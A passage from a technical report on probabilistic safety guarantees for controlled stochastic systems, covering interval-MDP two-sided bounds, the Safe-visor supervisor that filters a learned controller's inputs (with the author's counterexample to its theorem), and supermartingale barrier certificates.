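With δ at 0.01, subtraction gives 0.900 for the same run and multiplication gives 0.904, so the gain is large only when δ is large. Zhong and colleagues demonstrate their recursion with a δ of 0.1 and a horizon of 90 steps, which suit it well. For the motor, where δ is 0, both methods give the same result.

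### Bounds from both sides

To tell a dangerous machine from a loose proof, an engineer needs a lower limit on V_min as well as the certified bound.

An interval MDP supplies both limits. It gives each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single number. When the finite model stands for a continuous system, the engineer calculates the probability of landing in a given next cell from every point in the current one, and takes the smallest and the largest value. The true probabilities then lie within the intervals wherever in the cell the system is. (Engineers who estimate the probabilities from samples use the same kind of model, but their intervals are valid only with a certain confidence.)

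The recursion runs twice. Both times it takes the minimum over actions, as before. For the upper bound it uses the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow, and for the lower bound the least dangerous ones. In either case, the probabilities must add up to 1. This gives

lower bound ≤ V_min ≤ upper bound.

The following example shows one step for a single action, with the same values for the next cells in both calculations.

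| Next cell | Probability interval | Violation probability from there | Most dangerous choice | Least dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| near the border | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| well inside | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

To find the most dangerous choice, the program first gives every cell its lower limit, and these add up to 0.91. It then assigns the remaining 0.09 to the worst cells first, as far as their upper limits allow. The result is 0.03 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.055. Starting with the best cells instead gives 0.0289.

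If a full calculation ended with these two numbers, the certified bound would be at most 0.0261 above V_min, and no proof or controller could bring the violation probability below 0.0289. The designer would have to change the machine or the rule if η were 0.02, but if η were 0.04, refining the grid would make sense, especially in cells where the two bounds are far apart. But the lower bound covers only the inputs in the model. If the real machine can also use voltages between the listed ones, a policy that does so might be slightly safer, unless the intervals allow for those voltages too.

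Interval MDPs need neither δ nor ε. If the cell borders follow the label borders, every point in a cell has the same label, so the calculation does not lose a strip along the edge. But the intervals become very wide when the noise is small compared with the cells. In the motor's 40 × 40 grid, the probability of landing in a particular cell can range from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on where in its current cell the motor starts. The upper bound then assumes the most dangerous starting point at every step.

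The (ε, δ)-relation can also produce two-sided bounds. Haesaert and Soudjani pair their robust recursion with an optimistic one, which gives an upper bound on the probability of satisfying the rule, and hence a lower bound on the probability of violating it. The two bounds can be very far apart. With a δ of 0.01 and 100 steps, the robust recursion's upper bound on the violation probability is at least 0.634 for a safety rule.

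Zhong and colleagues calculate only the pessimistic bound for their quadrotor. For each of three rules, they compare it with 100,000 simulated runs, all of which satisfied the rule. The table gives the guarantees as violation probabilities, along with the older method's error e for the same cell size.

| Rule for the quadrotor's distance | Steps | Certified bound | Observed violations | Error e of the older method |
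|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay within 0.7 for a minute | 1,200 | 0.0074 | none | 35,860 |
| come within 0.5 in five seconds | 100 | 0.0523 | none | 4,356 |
| come within 0.45 in two seconds and stay there briefly, without ever exceeding 0.8 | 40 | 0.0125 | none | 1,345 |

As in the motor's simulation, this puts the violation probability below about 0.00003 with 95% confidence, so the certified bounds are at least 240 times too high for the simulated conditions. The grid does not account for the whole gap, because the bounds cover a ground vehicle that always accelerates in the most harmful way, whereas the simulated vehicle accelerated at random. Simulating a vehicle that follows the worst-case policy from the finite model would give a fairer comparison. Zhong and colleagues did not attempt this because a rational opponent's best response is hard to calculate for the continuous system.

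## The Safe-visor supervisor: accepting or rejecting each input

The robust recursion gives a certified bound for a machine that the safety advisor always controls. For a quadrotor that must stay within 0.7 of a ground vehicle for a minute, this bound is 0.0074. If the designer sets η at 0.01, that leaves 0.0026 for the risks a learned controller adds. At each step, the Safe-visor supervisor checks whether accepting the proposed input would keep the risk within η.

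### One control step

In the 2021 version, Zhong and colleagues have the supervisor go through the same cycle whenever the sensors report a new state:

1. The automaton reads the label of the measured output and moves to its next state.
2. The supervisor updates the finite model's state, using that model's last input and the noise implied by the measurement. For the motor, this noise is the difference between the measured and the predicted speed and current.
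3. The learned controller proposes an input, and the safety advisor computes its own.
4. The supervisor looks for inputs of the finite model that would keep the two models matched with probability at least 1 − δ if the machine executed the proposal. If there are none, it rejects the proposal.
5. Otherwise it estimates the probability of a violation over the whole horizon, assuming that the machine executes the proposal now and the safety advisor drives afterwards. It accepts the proposal if the estimate is at most η.
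6. The machine executes the accepted proposal or the advisor's input, and the finite model receives the corresponding abstract input.

### Inputs that the finite model cannot follow

The safety advisor's inputs always pass the matching test in step 4 because the interface function adds a correction that brings the two models closer together. The learned controller's inputs have no such correction, so the supervisor rejects some harmless inputs because no input of the finite model has a similar enough effect.

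In the two-car example, the unverified controller picks the rear car's input at random between −8 and 8. Based on the published constants, the inputs that the finite model can match at any moment span a range of at most about 8.4, so at least 47% of random inputs fail the matching test, whether or not they are dangerous. In simulation, the supervisor rejected 72.73% of the inputs, so the matching test alone accounts for more than three fifths of the rejections.

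For the motor, the voltages that match a given abstract voltage span at most 0.227, and the abstract voltages are 0.225 apart, so almost every proposal has a match when both models are in the same state. If their speeds differ by 0.1, close to the largest mismatch the relation allows, the span shrinks to about 0.11 and roughly half of all voltages have no match. Dividing the voltage range into 80 pieces instead of 40 would give most of these voltages a match and only double the size of the transition table.

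### Survival so far and survival to come

Write ŝₖ and qₖ for the states of the finite model and the automaton at step k, and âₖ for the finite model's input. Let Safe(q) be the set of finite-model states ŝ′ for which no automaton state in Q_ε(ŝ′, q) is in F. If the finite model moves to a state in this set and the match holds, the real output cannot have broken the rule at that step. For a bad-prefix automaton, the estimate for a matching abstract input â is

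E = 1 − C₁ · C₂, where

C₁ = the product over z = 1, …, k of (1 − δ) · Σ P̂(ŝ′ | ŝ_{z−1}, â_{z−1}), with each sum running over the states ŝ′ in Safe(q_{z−1});

C₂ = (1 − δ) · (1 − Σ P̂(ŝ′ | ŝₖ, â) · max V_{H−k−1}(ŝ′, q′)), where the sum is over all ŝ′ and the maximum is over all q′ in Q_ε(ŝ′, qₖ).

C₁ covers the past. For each step already taken, it contains the probability, calculated just before that step, of getting through it without a violation. C₂ covers the future. It is a lower limit on the probability of surviving from now on if the machine executes the proposal and the advisor then takes over, and V comes from the advisor's robust recursion. (The printed formula for C₂ looks up the automaton state from the current cell. The proof uses the next cell, which must be what is meant.)

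The delivery cart example shows how the factors combine. Suppose the cart runs for three steps with η = 0.1 and an exact model, so δ and ε are 0. At each step, the learned controller proposes the shortcut along the rim, which has a 0.04 probability of a fall.

| Step | C₁ | C₂ | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0.959 | 0.041 | accept |
| second | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.078 | accept |
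| third | 0.9216 | 0.96 | 0.115 | reject |

In this case the test works as intended. The supervisor allows two shortcuts and blocks the third. The total violation probability is then 0.078, because slow driving from the clear state carries no risk in the last step.

C₁ can only fall during a run. Once it is below 1 − η, the supervisor rejects every later proposal, however safe, until the run ends. The safety advisor's steps also reduce C₁ if they carry any risk, so a single risky step can exclude the learned controller for the rest of the run. A positive δ has the same effect even when there is no danger. With δ at 0.01 and η at 0.1, the estimate is at least 1 − 0.99¹¹, or 0.105, at the eleventh input, and the supervisor accepts nothing from then on.

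For rules with good prefixes, the estimate multiplies the probability that the run has not yet fulfilled the rule by the probability that the advisor will fail to fulfil it later. It then adds an allowance for broken matches.

The supervisor computes all this quickly because each new step adds one factor to C₁, and the number of operations for C₂ is proportional to the number of cells times the number of matching inputs.

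### Why the worst matching input

Several abstract inputs may match the same proposal, and each gives a different C₂. Zhong and colleagues use the input with the highest estimated violation probability, so the proposal passes only if every matching input passes. The supervisor then feeds this input to the finite model.

This hardly matters for the motor, where there is rarely more than one match. It matters a good deal for the quadrotor in the 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues. If both models are in the same state and the learned controller proposes no acceleration, every abstract acceleration up to 1.76 m/s² in either direction matches. That covers all 13 accelerations in the finite model. The estimate therefore describes a quadrotor that accelerates at up to 1.2 m/s² in the worst direction, although the real one would not accelerate at all. (The paper prints 0.12 as the limit on the abstract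 acceleration, but its other constants fit 1.2.)

The argument from the relation requires only an input that keeps the match, and every candidate does. Using the least dangerous match would therefore probably be just as sound, at least when δ is 0, and the supervisor would accept more inputs.

### A counterexample to the theorem

Zhong and colleagues state that a system with this supervisor violates the specification with probability at most η, whatever the learned controller does. The decision rule as printed does not guarantee that bound. The counterexample below is this report's own calculation.

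In one example, the horizon is two steps, η = 0.5, and the finite model is exact, so δ and ε are 0. The start state has only one input, which leads with probability 0.5 to a doomed state and otherwise to an open state. In the doomed state, no violation has occurred yet, but one will occur at the next step whatever the input. In the open state, the safety advisor's input never causes a violation, while the learned controller's input causes one with probability 0.5.

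| State | C₁ | C₂ for the proposed input | Estimate | Decision | Violation probability from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | accept | 0.75 |
| doomed | 1 | 0 | 1 | reject | 1 |
| open | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | accept | 0.5 |

The total violation probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, well above η. The advisor alone would have kept it at 0.5.

The error arises in the open state. By then the run has avoided the doomed state, which it had a 0.5 probability of entering, but C₁ is still 1 because entering that state is not itself a violation. If the violation happened immediately on that branch, C₁ would be 0.5, the estimate would be 0.75, and the supervisor would reject the input. The estimate therefore includes a past risk only if the violation would have been immediate.

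The theorem's stated assumptions allow the example. The theorem covers finite systems, and an exact copy of such a system satisfies the relation. The advisor's own violation probability is at most η.

The proof in the paper's appendix fails at its last step. It writes the probability of survival as a sum over all runs and correctly shows that this sum is at least as large as a product of survival probabilities along one worst run. The last step, that the supervisor keeps this product at 1 − η or more on every run, is false because the supervisor tests only the learned controller's proposals. When it rejects one, it uses the advisor's input without testing it, and the product is 0 on the doomed branch.

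The excess can be much larger than in this example. Suppose η is 0.01 and the advisor can avoid every risk. At each step, the learned controller proposes an input that leads to a doomed state with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. C₁ stays at 1 and the estimate at 0.01, so the supervisor accepts every input. After 300 such inputs, the violation probability is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95.

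The rule for good prefixes fails in the same way if "doomed" means that the run can no longer fulfil its task. The rule in the 2023 paper also fails this way. It has the same two factors and becomes identical when the adversary has only one possible move. The proof sketch in that paper also relies on testing only the accepted inputs. The guarantee cannot be proved without an extra assumption or a stricter test. Later work, such as Zhong (2023), in *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems*, may supply one of these, so it is worth checking before relying on the guarantee.

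The theorem does hold if the advisor can prevent any violation from every state where the rule is still unbroken. C₁ then accounts for all the risk taken so far, and the advisor's own steps don't change it. The motor very nearly meets this condition. According to its published equations, a single step at a suitable voltage brings the speed from either edge of the middle band back to about 2π and keeps the current within its limits.

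The quadrotor must stay within 0.5 m of the vehicle. Because it has inertia, a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Under the equations in the 2023 paper, a quadrotor that is 0.49 m from the vehicle and moving away at 0.4 m/s will be about 0.52 m away a tenth of a second later, even if it brakes as hard as it can.

### Adding up the extra risks

The incurred-risk test of Heck and colleagues blocks the learned input in the first example. V_min is 0.5 at the start, so the allowance η − V_min is 0. The run reaches the open state with probability 0.5, and the learned input there adds 0.5 to the risk of the safest input. The incurred risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which exceeds the allowance. Unlike C₁, this calculation starts from V_min, which already includes the risk from the doomed branch.

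That test does not protect against every controller, because it gives little weight to risks on unlikely branches. Leaving out the weights makes it safe. Let Q(sₖ, aₖ) be the violation probability if the machine executes aₖ in state sₖ and the advisor drives afterwards, and let V(sₖ) be the advisor's own violation probability from sₖ, each for the number of steps left. The supervisor then accepts a proposal only if the sum of

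Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)

over all the inputs executed so far, including the new one, is at most η − V_min. The advisor's inputs add nothing to this sum.

The proof is also this report's own. On average, V changes at each step by exactly the extra risk of the executed input. V ends at 1 if there was a violation and 0 otherwise, so the violation probability is V_min plus the expected total extra risk. If no run's total exceeds η − V_min, the violation probability cannot exceed η. The same argument works with the values from the robust recursion, at least when δ is 0.

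In the example with 300 risky inputs, the first one uses up the whole allowance of 0.01 and the supervisor blocks the rest. But the test can be too strict. In the five-state model with η at 0.5, the supervisor blocks the reckless action on both sides and leaves all of η unused, because the extra risk of that action is 1.

### What changed between 2019 and 2023

The 2019 design by Zhong and colleagues handled only safe sets, and its guarantee did not include the discretisation error (the error from dividing the state space into cells). The 2021 version added automata and the (ε, δ)-relation to this design.

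*Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended the architecture to systems with an opponent, and the 2023 paper tested this on a quadrotor. At each step, the opponent chooses a disturbance after seeing the controller's choice. C₂ therefore assumes the most harmful disturbance. So does every factor of C₁, even though the supervisor has already recorded the actual disturbance for each past step.

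The 2023 paper credits the 2021 work with making the 2019 guarantees less conservative and, separately, with allowing rules written as automata. The automaton can reduce conservatism when the rule depends on history. With the same rule and grid, the relation raises the bound because it includes the discretisation error. Including this error makes the bound valid. The relation can lower the bound only indirectly, when a smaller model allows a finer grid.

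The experiments in the 2021 and 2023 papers do not separate these effects. Both papers compare the supervised system with an unsupervised one, and the 2021 paper also compares it with the safety advisor alone, but neither compares it with the 2019 version. In the motor simulation, the automaton could not have helped, because the rule was already equivalent to a safe set. A proper test would keep the system, controller and η fixed and vary only the rule (automaton or safe set) and the error terms (included or left out).

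The quadrotor experiment is the closest to such a comparison. In the east–west direction, the quadrotor must stay within 0.5 m of the vehicle. In the north–south direction, it has the same limit, and whenever it comes within 0.3 m, it must also be within 0.4 m one step later and within 0.45 m two steps later. The model, the grid and the learned controller are the same for both rules. In simulation, the supervisor accepted 92.75% of the inputs under the east–west rule and 92.40% under the north–south rule.

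These figures show that the extra requirement barely reduced acceptance, but they don't measure how much using the automaton increased it. Measuring that would require replacing the second rule with the safe set "always stay within 0.4 m" and repeating the experiment. The automaton did add computing time. Constructing the safety advisor took about 1.2 hours for the first rule and 5.2 hours for the second, whose automaton has four states to calculate instead of one.

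### Two cars and a motor

In the 2021 paper, Zhong and colleagues simulated each of their two systems 100,000 times. The two cars had to reach a distance between 0 and 3 and stay there briefly, and η was 0.1. With random inputs and no supervisor, 55.87% of the runs met this requirement. The supervisor accepted 27.27% of the inputs and kept the system within η.

Random inputs are a demanding test of safety, but they reveal little about permissiveness because they contain no useful behaviour to preserve. The starting position also made the supervisor's task harder than it looks. The cars began 2.5 apart, which is within the target range but outside the narrower range, about 0.8 to 2.2, that is treated as certain in the finite model.

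The motor's controller was a neural network trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous inputs. Its target speed was 2.1π, except during 2,500 of the 21,000 steps, when the target was 1.78π. The supervisor kept every run within the rule but rejected about 15% of the network's inputs.

The lower target probably explains many of these rejections. The middle band begins at 1.75π, but with ε at 0.1138 the recursion counts finite-model speeds up to about 1.786π as possible violations. The lower target falls inside this forbidden strip. The 2,500 steps with that target make up 11.9% of the run. If the supervisor rejected every input in those steps, they would account for more than three quarters of all rejections.

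On the finest of the six grids, the strip ends at about 1.774π, just below the target, so the supervisor might have allowed the motor to hold it. Zhong and colleagues report the certified bound and the computing time for each grid but not the acceptance rate, which would have shown directly how much less the supervisor interferes on a finer grid.

The absence of violations is evidence that this motor is safe with this network, but it is only weak evidence for the theorem. The motor can recover from almost any state in a single step, so there are hardly any doomed states on which the decision rule could fail. The forbidden strip also keeps accepted inputs well away from the real border. A supervisor with an unsound test can stay within η in practice because other parts of the calculation are conservative.

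### The quadrotor in simulation and in the laboratory

In the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues had a trained network guide a quadrotor as it followed a ground vehicle along a clover-shaped path for one minute, or 600 steps. They set η at 0.01 in each direction (the paper uses η for the required probability of success, 0.99). They simulated the task with 10,000 realisations of the noise, and in the physical test they measured positions and speeds with a motion-capture system.

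| Setting | Direction | Inputs accepted | Runs without a violation, supervised | Runs without a violation, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulation | east–west | 92.75% | 100% | 100% |
| simulation | north–south | 92.40% | 100% | 100% |
| laboratory | east–west | 2.50% | 100% | 0% |
| laboratory | north–south | 8.00% | 100% | 0% |

The network needed no supervision in simulation, so the 7% to 8% of inputs that the supervisor rejected were harmless under those conditions. Zhong and colleagues attribute these rejections to the opponent in the model, which always accelerates in the most harmful way, whereas the simulated vehicle followed its path.

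In the laboratory, the network performed much worse and broke both rules when it flew the quadrotor unsupervised. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the training model did not match the physical system because it omitted environmental noise and disturbances. With the supervisor, the quadrotor kept to both rules, but the safety advisor supplied nearly all the control inputs. This mattered less than it would for a delivery cart, because staying close to the vehicle was both the safety rule and the network's task.

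The two acceptance rates correspond to 15 and 48 inputs out of 600. Rates this low could result from a permanent lockout, in which C₁ falls below 0.99 within the first few seconds and the supervisor rejects every later input, or from a network that kept proposing dangerous inputs. A plot of C₁ over time would distinguish the two explanations. If the cause was a lockout, the supervisor may have blocked many inputs that carried no risk.

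The supervisor's computing time averaged 3 to 4 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available. The paper does not state how many laboratory runs the percentages represent. Confirming a violation probability below 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 300 flights without a violation.

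## Supermartingale certificates: bounds without a grid

The quadrotor's safety advisor took hours to compute because the recursion computes a value for every cell of a grid. A supermartingale certificate, also called a stochastic barrier function, replaces this table of values with a single function of the state, such as a polynomial or a small neural network. Engineers prove a few inequalities about this function, and a general theorem then gives a bound on the violation probability.

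### From an average to a probability

The function B has to meet three conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- B(s) ≥ 1 in every bad state.
- From every state that is not bad, the average of B over the next states is at most B(s).

The values of B along a run then form a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. The bound is

P(the run ever reaches a bad state) ≤ B(s₀).

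To see why, suppose each run stops when it first reaches a bad state or after n steps, whichever comes first. No step raises the average of B, so its average at the stopping point is at most B(s₀). B is at least 1 for runs that stopped in a bad state and at least 0 for the others, so the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most B(s₀) for any n.

This is Ville's inequality, which *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states for a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. The probability that such a supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Applying this to B/B(s₀) gives the form above.

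The third condition is often too strict. The DC motor has unbounded noise and will break its rule eventually, so no function that meets all three conditions can start below 1. For a horizon of H steps, engineers allow the average to rise by up to c per step, and the same argument gives

P(violation within H steps) ≤ B(s₀) + c · H.

Over a run as long as the motor's, c has to be as small as the finite abstraction's δ.

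### When the bound is exact

Suppose a walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 starts at 1, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and ends at 0 or 10. Reaching 10 is the violation. The function B(x) = x/10 meets the three conditions, and its average doesn't change at any step. The certified bound is 0.1, which is exactly the probability that the walk ever reaches 10.

The bound is exact here because B never falls on average, every run that reaches 10 lands exactly on it, where B is 1, and every other run ends at 0, where B is 0. If any of these conditions fails, the certified bound is higher than the true probability.

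| Walk | Violation | True probability | Bound from x/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up with probability 0.5 | ever reaching 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| up with probability 0.5 | reaching 10 within ten steps | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| up with probability 0.4 | ever reaching 10 | 0.009 | 0.1 |

Within ten steps, the fair walk can reach 10 only by moving up nine times in a row, which has probability 1/512. After ten steps, the other runs have either ended at 0 or are still between 0 and 10. B is positive for those still in between, and the bound counts this as risk.

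Permitting a rise doesn't help in this case. For a small c, the best function starts at 0.1 − 9c, because the walk lasts nine steps on average. The horizon adds 10c, which brings the total to 0.1 + c, so c = 0 is best. A permitted rise lowers this bound only if the horizon is shorter than nine steps.

In the last row of the table, the bound is loose because the certificate is a straight line. It rises at a constant rate from 0 to 10, although a walk that tends downwards seldom climbs far. The curve (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) is also a certificate, and its value at 1 is the true probability, 0.009.

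### The value function as the tightest certificate

A certificate may also depend on the step. It then consists of functions B₀, …, B_H, each at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on bad states, and the average of Bₖ₊₁ over the next states from s must not exceed Bₖ(s). For a fixed controller, the probability of a violation in the remaining steps meets these conditions, and the average equals Bₖ(s) at every step before a violation. No other certificate can be lower anywhere, because this probability takes the lowest allowed values at the last step, 1 on bad states and 0 elsewhere, and averaging backwards preserves that order.

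The backward recursion therefore computes the tightest certificate. For the fair walk at position 3 with six steps left, the recursion gives 0, because reaching 10 takes at least seven steps, while x/10 gives 0.3. On a finite MDP, the risk-budget shield's β is also a certificate, because one step of the recursion must not increase it.

When a violation has no deadline, the value function doesn't depend on time. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, point out that the probability of ever leaving a safe region is itself a valid certificate for that region. So a tight certificate always exists, but writing it down requires already knowing that probability. In practice, engineers search a family of functions, such as polynomials of a fixed degree, and usually drop the dependence on time.

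### Certificates and grids on the same system

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that certificates and grids both approximate this recursion from above. A grid's value is constant within each cell but changes with the time left. The usual certificate varies smoothly with the state and doesn't depend on time. Instead, its expected value may rise by at most a constant c at each step, and c must be large enough for the worst state.

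They compare the two on a very simple system. At each step, normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a point on a line. The point starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The grids are interval models with cells 0.1 and 0.02 wide. The table gives the results as violation probabilities.

| Method | Certified bound |
|---|---|
| polynomial of degree 2 | 0.999 |
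| polynomial of degree 4 | 0.1725 |
| polynomial of degree 8 | 0.1621 |
| polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | 0.1614 |
| neural network, two layers of 32 neurons | 0.198 |
| function equal to 1 on bad states and 0 elsewhere | 1 |
| grid of 20 cells | 0.249 |
| grid of 100 cells | 0.025 |
| true violation probability | 0.0116 |

The best polynomial gives a bound that is too high by a factor of about 14, while the finer grid's bound is too high by a factor of about 2. The coarse grid gives a looser bound than a polynomial of degree 4, so a grid is tighter only if it is fine enough.

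A uniform c can make the bound uninformative, as the function that is 0 on all safe states shows. Its starting value is the best possible, but a point right at the border leaves the safe set with probability 0.5 at the next step. So c is 0.5, and the bound over ten steps is 1, its maximum. A good certificate must rise gradually towards the border, which keeps c small but raises the starting value.

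Raising the degree from 12 to 16 does not change the bound, which suggests that the family of functions is no longer the main source of slack. A rough calculation supports this: if we replace the ten steps with continuous random motion of the same spread, the best function of any shape with a constant c gives a bound of about 0.15, while the true probability is about 0.018. Most of the slack in this example therefore comes from using a function that does not depend on time.

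Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the grid's bound converges to the optimal violation probability as the cells shrink. Certificates with a constant c have no such guarantee in general. But finding one takes a single optimisation, though often a hard one, whereas the grid needs a small linear programme for every cell at every step, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the state dimension. The number of terms in a polynomial certificate also rises steeply with the state dimension, as does the work of proving that a neural network certificate meets the conditions in every state.

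A failed search is also harder to interpret. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that failing to find a valid certificate does not show whether the system is safe. With an interval model, the lower bound can show that the problem lies in the system itself.

### Sharper inequalities and more flexible functions

Ville's inequality uses only the average change of B. If the engineer also knows how much B varies, other inequalities can give a lower bound. One is David Freedman's, from 1975. Suppose B never rises by more than a in one step, and the variances of its steps add up to at most v over the horizon. The probability that B rises by r or more within the horizon is then at most

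exp(−r² / (2(v + a·r/3))).

For ten steps of the fair walk, measured in positions, r is 9, a is 1 and v is 10. Freedman's bound is then exp(−81/26), or about 0.044, which is less than half of Ville's 0.1 but more than twenty times the true probability. Because v grows with the horizon, Freedman's bound is above Ville's from 15 steps on, and for 100 steps it is about 0.67.

Building the function from pieces reduces the other source of slack. In the walk that moves up with probability 0.4, a certificate may become 1.5 times steeper at any position, because the downward drift offsets the bend. One bend at position 1 lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.069, and bends at 1, 2 and 3 lower it to 0.035. With a bend at every position from 1 to 9, the pieces reproduce the exact curve and the bound is 0.009, but the certificate has then become a grid. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) and *Piecewise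 Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) are about certificates built from pieces.

Samari and colleagues describe a relaxation of the third condition for systems that get closer to danger before moving away. The expected value of a k-inductive certificate may rise by a limited amount at each of up to k − 1 single steps, as long as it does not rise overall across any k consecutive steps. This makes the search for a certificate more likely to succeed.

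*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bound for reach-avoid tasks, where a system must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Its certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe region, so Ville's inequality bounds the violation probability by 1/λ. At each step outside the target, the certificate must also fall, on average, to at most a fraction γ of its current value, so the run can't wander forever. If the certificate needs at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ, the bound improves to γᴺ/λ.

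The paper's example uses γ = 0.99, a step size of at most 0.1 and a certificate whose slope is at most 5. The bound falls from 0.1 to 0.082 for λ = 10 and from 0.01 to 0.0013 for λ = 100. The second figure is not attainable in the paper's test environment, a square with sides of length 3. Two points in it are at most 6 apart when distances along the two sides are added, so a certificate with slope 5 can climb by at most 30, which is too little for λ = 100. A steeper certificate could climb high enough, but it would also climb faster and make N smaller. Whatever the slope, N can't exceed the 60 steps needed to cross the square from corner to corner, so with this γ the new bound is never less than about 55% of the old one.

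### One certificate for each edge of the automaton

Žikelić and colleagues translate a logical rule into a graph whose edges are reach-avoid tasks, train a neural network for each edge, and prove a certificate for each network. They then multiply the success probabilities along a path. If three edges each have a certified success probability of 0.95, their product is 0.95³ = 0.857, so the certified bound on the violation probability is 0.143.

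Each edge's bound must hold from every state where the stage may begin. Suppose the second stage succeeds with probability 0.95 from one corner of its entry region and 0.99 from everywhere else, and one run in twenty enters at the corner. The stage then succeeds with probability 0.988 on average, but the product uses 0.95. The next stage adds a similar loss.

In the experiment, a robot moves through nine rooms, from the bottom left to the top right, with random noise at each step. A single network trained for the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and the attempt to certify it failed. Separate networks were certified with a guaranteed success probability of 33.0%. The path probably goes through the middle-left and middle-right rooms, since the guarantees for the three edges on that path, 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, multiply to 33.1%. The certified bound on the violation probability is therefore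 0.67, although none of the plotted runs enters an unsafe area.

Dividing a task further can lower the guarantee. For the trip along the bottom row to the far room, a single network has a certified success probability of 57.7%. When the trip is split at the room in between, the two networks have certified probabilities of 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to 53.6%. Since the networks differ, the gap is only a rough measure of the loss from multiplying. For the complete task, dividing gives the better guarantee, because the proof for the whole task fails while the three edges can be certified, though weakly.

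Engineers can also bound the probability of a violation by multiplying the bounds for the steps along each path and adding the products. In the motor's automaton, a run can go from "free" directly to "violated", or go to "committed" first. If the probability is at most 0.01 for the direct transition, at most 0.6 for the transition to "committed", and at most 0.05 for a later violation from the worst entry state, the total is at most 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.04. With a deadline, each certificate normally has to cover the full horizon, because the engineer doesn't know how long the earlier stages will take. In an automaton with many paths to a violation, the sum can easily exceed 1.

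### One certificate on the product model

A single function B(s, q) on pairs of system and automaton states avoids the multiplication. It must be at least 1 on every pair whose automaton state is "violated", and the three conditions otherwise stay the same. Because B is evaluated along the run through each change of automaton state, it accounts for where runs actually enter the next stage. The function is harder to find, however, because one proof has to cover all the stages together.

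Rules about infinite runs, such as "return to the charging station again and again", need more than this because no finite run can break them. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced certificates for all ω-regular rules, but they only prove that a rule holds with probability 1. In 2025, two groups extended such proofs to other probabilities, and each describes its certificate as the first to do so.

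Abate and colleagues split the proof into two certificates. The first gives an upper bound on the probability that a run leaves a chosen region. The second proves that runs that stay in the region satisfy the rule with probability 1. The probability of violating the rule is therefore at most the probability of leaving the region.

Their example is a walk that starts at 10, goes up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and has to reach 0, where it stays. It fails with probability 1 − (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.330. They choose the region from 0 to 49. The probability of reaching 50 before 0 is about 0.38, and its exact formula serves as the first certificate. The second is the distance to 50, which falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the walk can't remain between 0 and 50 forever. The bound of 0.38 is too high because some runs that reach 50 later return to 0. Moving the border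 from 50 to 200 lowers the bound to 0.330, which matches the true value to three decimal places.

Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable region always exists, giving the exact probability if the system is finite and otherwise coming as close to it as the engineer wants. These results hold for rules that don't depend on any finite beginning of the run, and combining the system with an automaton puts every ω-regular rule in this form. However, the second certificate might not exist even when the rule holds. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) solves this problem for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For these systems its certificates always exist, and they are exact for rules that hold with probability 1 and within any chosen error for the rest. This result doesn't cover a motor, whose speed and current are continuous.

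The theorems guarantee that a suitable function exists, but not that it is a low-degree polynomial, so the family of functions the software searches still limits how tight the bound can be. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that relaxing the non-negativity requirement substantially raises the success rate of such searches for rules that must hold with probability 1.

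The choice of automaton can also lower the computed success probability. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses automata that sometimes require a guess. For the rule "from some time on, stay in the safe zone forever", the guess is when the permanent stay begins. If the controller always postpones the guess, the product model gives a success probability of 0, whatever the real one is. Abate and colleagues use deterministic automata, which require no guesses.

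### Filtering a learned controller's actions

The networks in the nine-room experiment have certificates of their own, so they are no longer unverified. To supervise a controller that nobody has verified, an engineer needs a B for which every safe state has at least one action that keeps the average rise within c. When the learned controller proposes an action a in state s, the shield computes the average of B over the next states and lets the action through if

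Σ P(s′ | s, a) · B(s′) ≤ B(s) + c.

For a continuous system, an integral replaces the sum. If the proposed action fails the test, the shield substitutes one that passes, for example the closest such action. Every executed action then meets the condition, so the bound B(s₀) + c · H holds whatever the learned controller proposes.

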